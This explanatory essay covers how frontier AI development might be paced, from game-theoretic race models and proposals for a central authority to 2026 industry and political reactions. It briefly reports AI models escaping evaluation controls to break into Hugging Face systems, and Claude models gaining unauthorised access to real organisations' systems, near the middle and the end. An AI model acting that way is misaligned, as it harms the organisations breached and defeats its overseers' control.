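# Centralised and decentralised ways of coordinating AI development under uncertainty

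## What has to be coordinated, and what can be centralised

Frontier developers are the companies and state programmes that build AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the Chinese laboratories about six to seven months behind. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that international rules could focus on five to ten companies, because hardly anyone else can pay for the chips, buildings and electricity that a leading model needs. That estimate assumes that computing power will keep driving progress. Belfield acknowledges that large gains in algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the estimate.

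Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. The heads of several frontier developers now say they favour it, yet each has reasons not to slow down alone. Researchers study what set of rules, or mechanism, could get developers to slow down together, and how much of the coordination to give to one central body.

The first company to reach a new level of capability wins customers and investors, and its government may win a military lead, but a system that escapes its developer's control can harm everyone, including more careful rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this conflict. In the model, a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys what every laboratory stood to gain, while a contest over arrival dates decides who gets the commercial prize. Each laboratory therefore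 counts the whole benefit of its own speed but only its own part of the hazard, which is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet. (A hazard of 1 percent a month, kept up for a year, gives roughly an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.) With three equal laboratories, each ignores two thirds of the hazard it adds. Economists call such uncounted harm to others an externality. The laboratories in the model also ignore the losses of everybody outside the industry, so even a perfect agreement among them would give the danger too little weight.

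### Four functions

Centralisation is a matter of degree. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines it as the extent to which a single institution houses the coordination, oversight or regulation of an issue. The paper places world trade, under the World Trade Organization, near the centralised end of the spectrum, and environmental policy, with its hundreds of overlapping agreements, much closer to the decentralised end.

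A single scale from centralised to decentralised is too coarse for AI, because a scheme can centralise one function and decentralise another. Somebody has to set limits, monitor developers, enforce the limits and build the systems. Each of these functions is centralised when one body performs it for all actors, and decentralised when several actors perform it separately, with or without agreements among them.

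| Function | Centralised form | Decentralised form |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on limits | One authority sets a common rule, a limit that binds every developer at the same time | Each developer or each state sets its own limit |
| Observing conduct | One inspectorate visits every developer | Developers hire their own auditors or test one another's models |
| Enforcing limits | One authority can fine a developer or halt its work | States withhold chips, courts award damages, rivals retaliate |
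| Building systems | One joint project trains all frontier models | Companies and states build in competition |

Even if each function had only these two settings, there would be sixteen combinations. Nuclear arms control is a mixed case, which centralises observation but not enforcement. States agree on commitments in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether they keep them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks this pairing among the strongest precedents for AI. But the agency works by the consent of its members and cannot enforce anything by itself, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

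Belfield's proposal for AI divides the functions among four institutions. National regulators would assess large training runs and could refuse them. An international agency would harmonise and monitor the national regimes. A separate agreement would enforce the system by barring states without a certified regime from importing the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would also train frontier models together in a joint project, the only one of the four institutions that would build AI systems. Other scholars expect a much looser arrangement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the prospect of a "regime complex", in which many institutions overlap and none is in charge.

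Not all sixteen combinations make sense, because the functions depend on one another. A limit is effectively voluntary if nobody can check compliance, and inspection deters little if violations have no consequences. A joint project would end the race among its members, but somebody would still have to stop outsiders from starting a rival project.

### Two payoff tables

How much of this machinery the developers need depends on the game they are playing. Suppose that two developers, A and B, each choose either to race or to pace, for a prize worth an illustrative 100 points. If there is no catastrophe, each can expect 50 points when both move at the same speed. When only one races, it can expect 90 and the other 10. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. It happens with probability *p* if at least one of them races, and cannot happen if both pace.

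Let *p* be 20 percent. Each cell gives A's expected payoff first and then B's.

| *p* = 20% | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 50, 50 | 8, 72 |
| **A races** | 72, 8 | 40, 40 |

A does better by racing whether B paces (72 against 50) or races (40 against 8). Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 40 each when they could have had 50 each by pacing. This is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither can gain by changing its own conduct while the other's stays the same. Racing also imposes an externality, since A gains 22 points by abandoning joint pacing while B loses 42.

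Now raise *p* to 50 percent and change nothing else.

| *p* = 50% | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 50, 50 | 5, 45 |
| **A races** | 45, 5 | 25, 25 |

A developer whose rival paces now prefers to pace as well (50 against 45), so mutual restraint has become an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too, because a developer that paces while its rival races faces the same danger and gives up most of the prize.

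Researchers have built versions of both games. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development for nine rounds on average. The unsafe choice earns more in every round, whatever the other company does, but carries a risk of losing everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a similar race to compare a company that is always safe with one that is always unsafe, varying only the chance that the unsafe company loses all it has won. Below about 51.5 percent, unsafe development by both is the only equilibrium. Between that and about 92 percent, safe development by both is also an equilibrium, and above 92 percent it is the only one. This last range exists because each company in that experiment risks only its own winnings, so it can avoid the danger by being careful. When the danger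 is shared, one company's care protects it much less. Even so, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a comparable progression for two firms that share one disaster risk and can respond to each other's speed as they go. At first racing is the only equilibrium, then both racing and pacing are equilibria, and finally only pacing is.

In the first table, the developers need enforcement. A penalty of more than 22 points for racing makes joint pacing stable, and a penalty of more than 32 makes pacing the better choice whatever the rival does. In the second table, joint pacing is stable without a penalty, but each developer needs assurance that its rival will pace too. Pacing is the better choice only if a developer is more than 80 percent confident of this, so good observation might be enough.

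The developers may not know which table describes their situation. Racing against a rival who paces yields 90 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 50 as long as *p* is below 4/9, or about 44 percent. Which table applies depends on whether the true probability is above or below that threshold, and nobody has measured that probability.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Developers could manage this kind of ignorance if they could at least agree on the odds. Economists speak of risk when the probabilities are known, as they roughly are for an insurer with long records of house fires. A developer that gave each table an even chance could average them. The average danger would be 35 percent, and the developer would race. To prefer pacing, it would have to be more than 81 percent sure that the second table was correct, even if it were certain that its rival would pace.

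Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on the probabilities, the right model, or how to value the outcomes. People disagree about all three in AI development. On the probabilities, Gan runs the model with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and again with 25 percent. Neither figure is an estimate, and they fall on opposite sides of the 44 percent line. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. These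 figures cover different events over different periods, so averaging them would not make sense.

The choice of model matters just as much. In Gan's equations, slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for more months at each level. If the danger came only from having such systems in use, and at the same rate at every level, slowing down would increase the total danger. The tables above rule this out because they are based on the assumption that joint pacing is safe.

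The payoffs also leave out the harm done by delay. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a reader who gives great weight to the patients waiting for those cures will lower the 50 points that each developer gets from joint pacing. Even a small reduction, to anything below 45, makes racing dominate in the second table too.

### The question in 2026

These disagreements entered practical politics in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. They argued that society may need the option of a slowdown, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. By mid-September there were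 nearly 1,400 signatories, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). The signatories did not all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes one from Google who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but who signed because they think a plan is better than a panic. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, hoped the laboratories would start designing mechanisms before any government stepped in.

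During a cybersecurity evaluation in the same month, OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

That incident was one of two reasons that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave on 12 September for changing course. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous ones would behave. Now, the essay argues, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. It proposes three steps:

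1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

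The first step is about observing, and the other two are mostly about deciding, first among companies and then among states. On the third step, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Enforcement is the least developed part of the plan. Leicht argues that government would have to write any industry consensus into law to deal with defectors, and that the industry hasn't yet decided whether to agree on, for example, a ceiling on capabilities or a cap on the computing power used for research.

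Rival chief executives backed Amodei within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work. They agreed less on who should do the observing. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Musk had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release, while Hassabis had proposed a single standards body for the whole industry.

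President Trump refused. He said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and called the warnings a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, suspected an attempt to write rules that would hobble newer competitors. Sacks added that companies frightened by their own models could slow down without anyone's permission, and that they faced huge liability if those models did damage. The first table shows the problem with slowing down alone, since a developer that paces while its rival races gets 8 points. His point about liability is stronger, because the prospect of damages works like a penalty on racing, provided that the courts still function after the accident and the company can pay. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that Trump overstates the danger of losing to China. Chinese laboratories would be thirteen to fourteen months behind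 American ones if they did not benefit from following them closely, so a slower leader would also slow its pursuers somewhat.

Chinese state media read the essay as a move against China. The *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). Two days later, it published an article in which Chinese experts maintained that both American camps wanted to contain China (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). The complaint is largely about who decides, and Beijing might respond differently to a limit it had helped write. Singer thinks the position could soften if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, they agreed on an "incident line" for AI emergencies but on nothing that would slow either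 side (García Herrero, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, 2026).

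## When rivals restrain themselves, and how much a common rule adds

In a payoff table, each developer chooses once between racing and pacing. Real developers can choose from a range of speeds and adjust when they see what a rival does. Economists have recently built models with these features to find out when rivals would hold back voluntarily and how much a rule that binds all of them would add.

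### The original race model

Most of this work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *μ* is small, differences in safety affect who wins more than differences in skill do. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

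Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows any team's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case out of *n* in which the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and run a 50 percent risk of disaster, while five teams run an 80 percent risk. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

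The danger is lowest when the teams don't know one another's skill. A leader that can see the runner-up's skill takes only as much care as its lead allows, and with the same numbers the risk for two teams rises from 50 to 67 percent. These teams choose their safety level only once, so a team that sees a rival close behind can cut corners but can't offer to slow down if the rival does the same. The result is therefore limited evidence against opening developers to inspection as a way to slow a race.

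### Firms that can respond to each other

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a setting in which that offer is possible. Each of two firms chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which neither firm controls. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

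Until then, a firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profit at the rate exp(*αA* − *βB*). Its own progress raises its profit at the proportional rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers its profit at the rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at the rate *r*.

Two firms that are level with each other at the threshold can race for ever, or they can pace by advancing at speed *g*, in which case they never cross it. To see which they will do, take the simplest case, where the hazard is the same however far past the threshold the leader goes. When both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each loses profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α* but gets back (1 − *g*)*β*, because its rival is growing more slowly too. The net cost is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and in return the firms escape the hazard. A firm that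 slows alone gets nothing back from its rival, so it pays the full (1 − *g*)*α*. These two costs mark the borders between three regions:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it lies between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The middle region is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress reduces the other's profits. When the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace the growing hazard with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

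For example, if *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. As a multiple of a firm's current rate of profit, pacing for ever is then worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)), or 0.4, and racing for ever is worth 1/(2 + hazard).

| Hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
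| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

At 0.3 the firms simply prefer the race. No threat of retaliation could hold them to permanent pacing, because a firm that races can always secure the racing value for itself. It sets the frontier, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race, and its rival can at best keep level. (That doesn't quite prove that they will race without interruption. Fudenberg and Koh show that every equilibrium is an endless race only for firms that discount the future more heavily than these do.)

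At a hazard of 0.7, both firms would be 8 percent better off pacing, but the race can still continue. If a firm is level with a rival it expects to race regardless, slowing down only loses it ground, because the rival carries the frontier past the threshold anyway and the danger is the same. If the firm has a small lead, slowing gives it a short period of safety before the rival catches up. Slowing is then worthwhile only if racing is worth less than 1/(*r* + *β* − *gα*), which is 0.333 here. At a hazard of 0.7, racing is worth 0.370, so the leader races too. At 1.2, racing is worth only 0.313, so the leader gains by slowing even if the rival never does.

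A small advantage from racing can be enough to keep a race going. In an example where the hazard rises steadily with distance, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a leader whose rival is determined to race gets a payoff of 0.3448 from racing and 0.3396 from slowing down, a difference of 1.5 percent.

The same two firms can also hold each other to pacing at 0.7. Each firm paces as long as both always have, and if either races, both race from then on. This threat is credible because mutual racing is an equilibrium, so neither firm would gain by slowing down alone. The arrangement works only if each firm promptly sees how fast the other is moving, so hidden capabilities weaken it.

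A common rule therefore serves a different purpose in each region. At 1.2 it is hardly needed. At 0.7 it is needed to assure each firm that the other will pace, and once both are assured, neither gains by breaking it. At 0.3 it would have to bind both firms against their interests and would make both poorer, so the case for it would have to rest on losses to people outside the industry, which do not enter the firms' profits.

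### Firms that do not know the hazard

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard. Real firms would struggle to infer it from what they see. Rivals may race when the hazard is 0.3 because they prefer to, and when it is 0.7 because they distrust each other, but the two races look the same from outside. Firms that pace themselves learn nothing about the hazard either, because nothing dangerous happens below the threshold.

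Firms that agreed on the odds could average over the possible hazards, as with the payoff tables. If the hazard were equally likely to be 0.3 or 1.2, racing would be worth 0.374 on average and pacing 0.4, so both firms would prefer to pace. Disagreement about the hazard is more harmful, because a firm convinced that it is 0.3 would break a pact that a firm convinced that it is 1.2 would try to keep by itself.

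They would also need to know how fast safety research is moving. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A hazard of 0.3 then lies in the middle region, and a hazard of 0.7 lies in the region where racing is no longer stable. Faster safety research thus makes each system safer and also makes restraint easier to sustain. But when the hazard rises in proportion to distance, the racing equilibrium survives at low enough slopes even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

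Firms already past the threshold have less to gain from pausing, because they remain exposed to disaster until safety research catches up. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.7, two evenly matched firms would pause rather than keep racing only if the wait were shorter than about 0.07 units of time. A wait of that length carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, and discounting alone reduces the value of later profits by about a fifth.

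### Trust, and races that danger does not stop

Some weak evidence suggests that the industry's leaders see themselves in the middle region. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which predates the paper above, starts from these remarks. They are weak evidence because an executive who preferred the race could safely say the same thing as long as the condition looked unlikely to be met.

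*Racing to Ruin* describes a different danger, which comes from developing AI rather than using it and so ends when both firms stop. Stopping is permanent. If each firm sees the other's decisions immediately and both know that both are rational, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. At that level, a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stayed where it was. A firm that stops there can count on the other to notice and stop too.

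The result changes when a firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, both firms race until disaster, which is certain. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever approaches zero. Better observation can do harm when trust is intermediate, because a firm that expects to see quickly whether its rival has stopped is tempted to let the rival stop first. A rule setting a common stopping date would remove that temptation if both firms believed in it.

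In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, enough danger helps to stop firms. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion. Two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most mental work, and a catastrophe harms both equally, whoever caused it. Each player compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first. Because the harm from a catastrophe is the same in either case, only the advantage of being first affects the choice, and the players deploy even when they expect to lose by it. Tan calls the range of conditions where this happens the "suicide region" and finds that it widens as the harm from a catastrophe grows.

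The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what a player expects its rival to do. Tan's players expect the rival to deploy anyway, so holding back would save nobody. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can hope that if they hold back, the rival will too. In a world like Tan's, stronger warnings about the danger would not slow anyone down, and only changing the payoffs or what players expect their rivals to do would help.

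### What a common rule could add

Gan quantifies the difference between a race and a common rule with a model of three developers. Each divides its computing power among customers, safety research (fixed at 5 percent) and capability research. Each chooses its share for capability research and keeps it throughout a takeoff period. This period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Reaching that endpoint early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent when all three are level.

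Gan then asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. He measures danger as the total hazard over the takeoff period, which is 1.39 when the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule, a month's delay needs to lower this total by only 0.0025, to make up for everyone receiving their profits a month later. For a developer in a race, it needs to lower the total by about 0.083, which is 33 times as much. Of that, 0.0025 is again due to the later profits, 0.005 to the hazard that the developer imposes on others and ignores, and 0.075 to the contest for the prize.

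| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A common rule that also moved 25 percent of computing power into safety research would bring the probability down to 4.1 percent.

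The fall from 75 to 6 percent is large, but it comes with a research share of 0.06 percent, which is nearly a halt. The developers in the model accept this because they lose so little by waiting. They count no income from customers in the meantime and no benefits of AI to anyone else, and no foreign rival is catching up. A rule with some prospect of political support would look more like the last row of the table, which still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

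The shares of the danger that come from the contest and from the externality depend on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If each developer must first count all the hazard its own research adds, the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent of that reduction under the common rule. The two effects multiply each other, since a developer that ignores most of the hazard responds more strongly to any reward for speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65 percent.

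The split matters for policy because a tax on hazard or strict liability for damage addresses only the externality. In this model, even a perfect tax or liability rule would leave a one in three chance of catastrophe, because the prize for arriving first would remain.

### Where the numbers come from

None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75 percent all come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The example also gives 40 percent as the risk that might remain if government capped the danger from each company on the advice of outside assessors. Gan uses that figure to set how quickly safety research reduces risk, by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would leave the same risk. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that the prize makes up half of what is at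 stake, and that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research.

Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that the last assumption holds. Gan therefore assumes the 18-month race and uses the model to calculate the 69 months under a common rule. As Gan concedes, the contest's dominance is also partly built in. If developers are racing that hard, and discounting and the externality explain less than a tenth of it, the contest has to explain the rest.

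When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, removing 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The contest's average share of the problem falls to 44 percent, so the externality becomes the larger part.

If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, the calibration fails because no strength of contest makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger into fewer months, so slowing down means spending extra time at very dangerous levels. A developer whose rivals choose 50 percent then does better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can. When Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, developers in a 9-month or 12-month takeoff put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research. The calibration fails in these cases because developers race even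 faster than the 50 percent share it assumes.

The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because discounting and the externality are then enough to push developers past 50 percent without any contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous than the average future. Still, anyone who thinks the risk at full speed is that low should disregard Gan's split between contest and externality. The fit also fails if a year's pause would leave the risk above about 49 percent, or if more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from systems in use rather than from training new ones.

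### When only one developer holds back

If one of Gan's three developers cuts its research share to the common-rule level of 0.06 percent and the other two are free to respond, they cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This is about 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound all three. Milder restraint by one developer achieves only a slightly larger fraction of what a matching common rule would. If one developer cuts its share to 10 percent, the probability is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent under a common rule at 10 percent.

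Gan shows that rivals respond to small acts of restraint by slowing down when the prize is large compared with the rest of what they stand to lose, and by speeding up when it is comparatively small. The baseline numbers happen to fall exactly on the border between these two cases.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about leading by example. Firms in their model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three teach, if a firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. That condition is demanding, since rivals have to believe the commitment. Gan also assumes that rivals take the restraint as given, but still finds that it achieves less than a third of what a common rule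 would.

Gan expects a voluntary pledge by all three developers to collapse, because at the agreed research share each would gain by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep such a pledge when the hazard lies in the middle region. The models differ because Gan's developers choose a research share once and stick to it, so nobody can punish a developer that breaks the pledge. Gan acknowledges that strategies that respond to rivals could change the result. How much a binding rule adds to a voluntary pledge therefore depends largely on whether developers can detect a breach and respond in time.

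Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each developer still gains as much as before from going faster. It could reduce the danger by increasing safety effort. If every developer put 25 percent of its computing power into safety research, the racers in the model would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, all they have left. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. If the audits made safety research more productive instead, faster racing would cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

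A fall of 21 points would be well worth having, even though a common rule at the same level of safety effort does far better. Gan's model also leaves out what auditors do. If they caught a dangerous system and got its developer to fix it, that would count in the Accord's favour. Turning the Accord into law would make the audits compulsory but would still let each developer choose its own speed.

### The number of developers

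In Gan's model, a race between two is much safer than a race among three.

| Developers racing | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Adding a developer gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and each developer then takes account of a smaller fraction of the total hazard. Both effects push developers to move faster. The table assumes, however, that five developers are no more dangerous in total than two when all move at the same pace. If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, individual developers may slow down as their number grows beyond three, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five developers.

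In Gan's model, each developer has its own computing power, which stays the same as others arrive. Going from three developers to two therefore means removing one developer along with its chips. A merger in which two companies pooled their chips would be closer to the model that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study. There, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and adding firms shifts more of it from safety to speed. They find that below a critical number of firms, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI, while above that number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda's explanation, which resembles Tan's, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

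The same critical number complicates proposals to ration chips. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. When there are few firms, UChicago Harris reports, extra resources may make the outcome safer because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability research. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private competitors to take more care.

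Some models, old and new, are exceptions to the rule that more competitors mean more danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams can lower the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams gamble then, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make deployment too early or too late. A reward for going first brings premature deployment, especially when the firms' technologies are similar. But a firm may also hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments, and then too few firms enter. Such waiting looks unlikely at the frontier in 2026, where no leading company is waiting for the others to go first, but it could matter for a new and untested kind of system.

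### Openness as a way to remove the contest

Gan finds that developers would slow to the pace of a common rule, without any rule, if each of them published every capability finding immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. The externality would also disappear, because each developer would weigh the danger against the benefit in the same proportion as the whole industry would. With three developers, one developer's research moves the shared frontier a third as far as the same effort from all three would, so it brings that developer a third of the benefit of earlier arrival and a third of the added hazard. In the baseline, removing the contest alone leaves capability research at 0.33 percent of computing power, while complete openness lowers it to 0.06 percent, the same as under the common rule.

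The openness in Gan's case differs from the kind that raises the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*. In that paper, teams learn how capable their rivals are, so a leader can judge how much care it can take without losing its lead. In Gan's case, teams receive their rivals' findings, so no team stays ahead.

Real publication would fall well short of the ideal. A developer that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes, which brings back part of the contest, and any research it keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again. Foreign developers who stay outside the arrangement can also read the published findings and build on them in secret. Gan's model treats loss of control as the only danger, but open publication would also give the findings to people who want to use AI to do harm.

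A narrower form of openness may be more practical. AI Futures Project proposes that government require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research and publish the code and results. The share would start at about 5 percent and eventually rise to perhaps 25 percent, and auditors could approve exceptions. An inspector would find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, since much work is both. Publication makes the distinction less important, because a company that used this computing power to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. However, companies may keep their best methods out of any experiment they have to publish, which would make the safety work less useful. Within one country, the group would require publication only of safety research. For an agreement that included China,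 and so also bound the main foreign rivals, it has recommended publishing all AI research.

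## What a central body needs to know, and who will tell it

The common rule in Gan's model reduces the danger so sharply partly because whoever writes it knows the hazard, the size of the prize and the effect of another month's delay. A real authority would start out knowing none of these. The companies it wants to slow down hold much of the evidence as private information, meaning facts that others cannot observe directly. Economists have long argued over whether to pass such knowledge to a central decision-maker or leave decisions to the people who already have it.

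### Knowledge in many hands

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the choice between central planning and competition depends on which makes fuller use of existing knowledge. He conceded that a well-chosen panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but thought no panel could have knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is sailing half empty. Such knowledge soon goes out of date, and it is lost in statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that may matter for the decision. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions that depend on it to the "man on the spot".

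That person still needs to know what everybody else needs, and prices convey it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without having to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it.

Only half of this argument carries over to AI. Engineers at a frontier developer know things about their models that no regulator knows. But they face no price that reflects how much danger their next step adds for everybody else, which is why the externality exists. Hayek's concession to the experts also fits AI badly, because frontier developers keep much of their science secret and so hold general knowledge as well as local knowledge.

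Sometimes the people on the spot don't know either. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A regulator who had asked Anthropic about such cases a month earlier would have learned nothing, even from an honest answer.

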